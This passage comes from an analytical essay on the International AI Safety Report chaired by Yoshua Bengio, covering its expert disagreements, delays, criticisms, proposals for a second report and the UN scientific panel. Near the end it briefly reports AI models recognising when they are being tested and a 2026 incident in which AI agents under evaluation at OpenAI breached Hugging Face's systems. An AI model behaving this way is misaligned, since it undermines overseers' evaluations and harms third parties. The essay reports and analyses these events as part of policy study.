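The main finding was how much the experts disagreed. Some thought AI progress would most likely slow down, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. They also disagreed about how likely mass unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and a loss of human control were, and when they might happen. Bengio and the other contributors attributed much of this disagreement to different expectations about how fast AI would progress, what steps society would take against the risks, and how well those steps would work. They were more certain that deepfakes, scams and biased outputs were already harming people, and that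 no existing technique could give a quantitative guarantee that an advanced model was safe.

The conclusion went slightly beyond summarising research. It invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a serious danger is no reason to delay acting on it, and called for urgent work to build consensus and for resources to address the risks. This advice on priorities was far from a proposal for a law, but it still fits awkwardly with the UK's ban on policy recommendations.

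The interim report came out in the second quarter of 2024, as planned. The final report was due in the fourth quarter but appeared on 29 January 2025, about four weeks late. In its May 2024 press release, the UK government had said it expected the final report by the end of the year and in time for France's AI Action Summit, which took place in February 2025. The delay did little harm, because ministers still had the findings when they met.

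### The Chair's own criticisms

Bengio himself listed the report's shortcomings in a note at the end. The short timetable had forced difficult decisions about procedure and scope, and many important issues received little or no attention. He wanted the next edition to draw on more research and to state more openly how convincing particular studies were. Such openness matters because readers depend on the writers to tell them which unreviewed results to trust.

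Bengio's team had consulted only a few civil society organisations and had deliberately excluded company representatives. The report still cited companies' research, so companies could influence the findings through what they chose to publish, but their staff could not correct mistakes or supply newer data. It was also hard to keep contributors separate from industry. One senior adviser, Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, took a job at Meta after contributing.

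The January 2025 edition widened the consultation. Bengio had invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence, and the Australian government names several Australian contributors from both, including the Gradient Institute and Harmony Intelligence. The total number of experts rose to 100, according to *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025). Letting companies contribute brought back some of the conflict of interest Bengio had tried to avoid, though the writers still decided what to use.

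Bengio had also promised more on the environment and on the global "AI divide", the unequal distribution of AI's benefits. Ali lists environmental impact among the risks in the new edition, but the interim report already had short sections on both subjects, so their presence alone does not show an improvement. The January section on the divide dealt mainly with research and development, which is narrower than the subject Bengio had raised, because a country can benefit from AI it did not build.

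Extra time helped less with the problem of keeping up, as Bengio's last-minute note on OpenAI's o3 showed.

### First reactions

The commission won early praise from people close to it. A week after the Bletchley summit, Cuéllar (2023), then president of the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that the meeting's progress was a major diplomatic achievement. He considered the support for Bengio's report even more important than the new British and American AI safety institutes, and hoped it would lead to a permanent organisation.

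Cuéllar was partly judging his own idea, since he had signed Carnegie's proposal for a standing panel. He acknowledged that Carnegie staff had helped the UK with parts of the summit. He also overstated what the summit had achieved, writing that China had signed a commitment to test models before release, although China had not been part of the testing session.

Early doubts were more about the report's speed and emphasis than about whether to have one. Bell, the MP, had asked whether it would be out of date as soon as it appeared. At the summit, by Cuéllar's account, some delegates urged the others not to neglect bias, disinformation and job losses while pursuing more abstract catastrophes. Others wanted to discuss how poorer countries could share in the benefits. The interim report addressed the first group's concerns by covering those harms, but it did little for the second group because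 it did not set out to assess AI's benefits comprehensively.

The government's press release announcing the interim report quoted 13 experts besides Bengio. All of them had worked on the report, so their praise is weak evidence of its quality. The most informative comment came from Yi Zeng, China's nominee, who was glad that the report had incorporated his major suggestions. His comment shows that he took an active part in the work and was willing to say so publicly.

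Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* was aptly titled, but most of its text and all its quotations came from the press release. It even repeated the government's statement that the report was part of the Bletchley Declaration, although the declaration does not mention a report. Coverage like this made the report better known but did not test its findings.

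The London think tank Chatham House published a more independent assessment in July 2024. *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* called the report an "unprecedented, historic step". It argued that governments define AI safety according to their own political values, with China, for example, stressing sovereignty and social stability. Scientists can still work together across these divisions, it argued, because they are more comfortable than politicians with uncertainty and scrutiny. The report involved experts from countries as different as Japan, China and Saudi Arabia, which gives this argument some support.

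Chatham House wanted more disciplines represented, such as climate science, and more countries from outside the rich world. It also warned that some scientists bring their own political bias, and that politicians can co-opt experts or blame them. It was too generous in describing the report as "apparently developed by consensus", since Bengio could decide where the panel disagreed.

Ireland's nominee thought that the report was too negative. In the writers' defence, the UK had asked for an assessment of risks, and the report repeatedly mentioned AI's potential in medicine, education and research. It also stressed that nothing about the future of AI was inevitable. But a minister who read only this report would still have got a lopsided picture of the technology.

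The report put no probability on catastrophe. A single figure would have implied an agreement that the experts had not reached, although someone who shared Bengio's public fears could have complained that the report was too cautious without one.

### The case for two reports

The most thorough criticism was about the report's design. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, drew on a workshop that Carnegie and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had held in July. They considered the interim report the most significant step so far towards a global understanding of the risks from advanced AI, but they saw four limitations:

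- It covered only general-purpose AI, and so left out facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which were already having large effects.
- It covered only risks, although many countries cared at least as much about benefits.
- It involved only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, under procedures that the UK had set unilaterally.
- It relied on published sources, with no means of using secret or proprietary data or of hearing from the public.

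The third criticism is partly qualified by the UK government's statement that Bengio and the panel agreed the procedures. Bengio had also begun to address the fourth by inviting evidence from companies and civil society, though this does not in itself give the writers access to confidential test results. Pouget and colleagues accepted that such limitations were inevitable in a new and urgent project, and were more interested in what should replace it.

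They start from the premise that countries need a shared scientific understanding of AI's risks before they can manage them together, and cite climate change, biodiversity and radiation as precedents. The premise is plausible for a broad agreement, but less so for a narrow one. At Bletchley, a group of like-minded governments and companies agreed to work together on testing models before Bengio's team had written any of its report.

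They then describe an ideal assessment. It would appear at least once a year, meet high scientific standards, cover all the important issues, include every region and win governments' acceptance. The difficulty is that these aims conflict:

- A report only on the risks of advanced AI can be quick, but it may frustrate countries that are more worried about missing out on the technology. A broader report is slower and gives governments more to argue about.
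- Peer-reviewed research is easier to trust, but it leaves out the companies' latest results.
- Governments are more likely to accept a text they helped to write, but they may also weaken it.

This is the strongest part of the argument, and the disputes at the IPCC illustrate the last conflict well.

Pouget and colleagues conclude that no single process can do everything and propose two. The UN would produce a broad report on risks and benefits every few years, with governments deeply involved, as in the IPCC. Independent academics would write a separate annual report on the risks of advanced AI, and governments would do little more than endorse its questions. This report would build on Bengio's and have a permanent host.

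There is a good case for two reports, but a weaker one for two organisations. One body could run both, and Pouget and colleagues concede that the UN conceivably could. They object that it would have less technical depth than a specialist host, and that the political process might compromise the independent one. These are reasonable concerns about the UN as it was in 2024, but better staffing and rules might have addressed them. Pouget and colleagues also think that if only one process were possible, a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable.

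They compared three possible hosts for the annual report, and offered these ratings only as a starting point:

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resilience to political disputes | Global inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

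The institutes had the technical knowledge, but they were new, and it was unclear whether the network would welcome China. The OECD had long experience of producing expert reports every year, but it had a reputation as a club of rich countries. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body of scientific organisations, was less politically contentious but depended on funding for individual projects. Because no candidate was perfect, Pouget and colleagues advised keeping the British arrangement until another was ready, and the UK did so.

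### How the early judgements have held up

As Bell had worried, an annual report proved too slow to keep up with the field, so Bengio's team began publishing shorter "Key Updates" between editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities, and the second, in November, covered risk management. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the number of companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but it was uncertain how well the frameworks worked.

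The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before India's AI Impact Summit. Some of its findings show how quickly the evidence had changed. In 2024 the team had found no clear evidence that AI made pathogens easier to obtain than the internet did. By 2026, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, several companies had released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Those results did not prove that the models could give such help, so the team's caution in 2024 was reasonable, but a government still relying on the 2024 text would have been badly out of date.

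The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, while China continued to support the report. Pouget and colleagues had worried mainly about how to keep China involved. The US refusal strengthens their case for keeping an annual scientific report free of government approval, because Bengio could publish without American support, whereas the US could have held up an IPCC summary.

They were also right that a report on risks would not satisfy every country. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, welcomed the edition's practical approaches to safety but added that India and the global South also needed fair access to computing power and data. India stayed involved despite the report's narrow scope.

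### A second panel, at the UN

The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel in August 2025. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people applied, and the Assembly appointed 40 of them in February 2026. The members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two are from any one country. On 3 March they elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who has won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel must report every year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and the UN does not review or approve its findings.

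Pouget and colleagues had recommended a different UN process, one that closely involved governments. They warned that a purely scientific UN panel might dilute the discussion of risks without gaining much political legitimacy. According to a Council on Foreign Relations article, developing countries wanted governments to provide some guidance and have more say in nominations, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The article's author, Tony Oweke, had negotiated for the developing countries, so he was not a neutral observer. The resulting panel has a mandate from the whole UN, but governments do not have to accept its conclusions, and in this respect it is much closer to Bengio's report than to the IPCC.

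The UN panel has also worked faster than critics of the UN might have expected. It released its first report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting, while the interim report took six months. But governments took much longer to create the panel. They agreed to the idea in September 2024 and appointed the members 17 months later, which supports the UK's decision in 2023 not to wait for the UN. The July report was also only preliminary, and the panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

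The two reports differ most in breadth. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven areas, including education, agriculture, the economy, human rights and child safety. It therefore includes much of what critics found lacking in the interim report, including a fuller account of AI's benefits. Bengio and his co-authors narrowed the 2026 edition of the AI Safety Report to emerging risks at the frontier of AI.

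The UN report still overlaps a good deal with Bengio's. Its main topic is also general-purpose AI, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) discusses cyberattacks, models that recognise when someone is testing them, and the lack of reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems. In September 2026 the panel devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control, a central subject of Bengio's report. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains that the brief examined an incident that summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such briefs let the panel respond quickly, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes that they receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

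The panel's FAQ calls its position "distinct and complementary" but does not mention Bengio's report or explain how the two will share the work. For now, the clearest link is that four of the panel's 40 members worked on the interim report: Bengio; Hoda Heidari, one of its writers; Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee; and Teresa Ludermir, a senior adviser. But the panel differs from the interim report in its treatment of companies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, four panel members have their main jobs at big American technology firms.

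Pouget and colleagues had suggested sharing experts to coordinate two reports, but they also warned against tying the reports too closely. Having Bengio lead both should make it easier to avoid duplication. It also means that governments cannot treat agreement between the reports as agreement between two fully independent groups.
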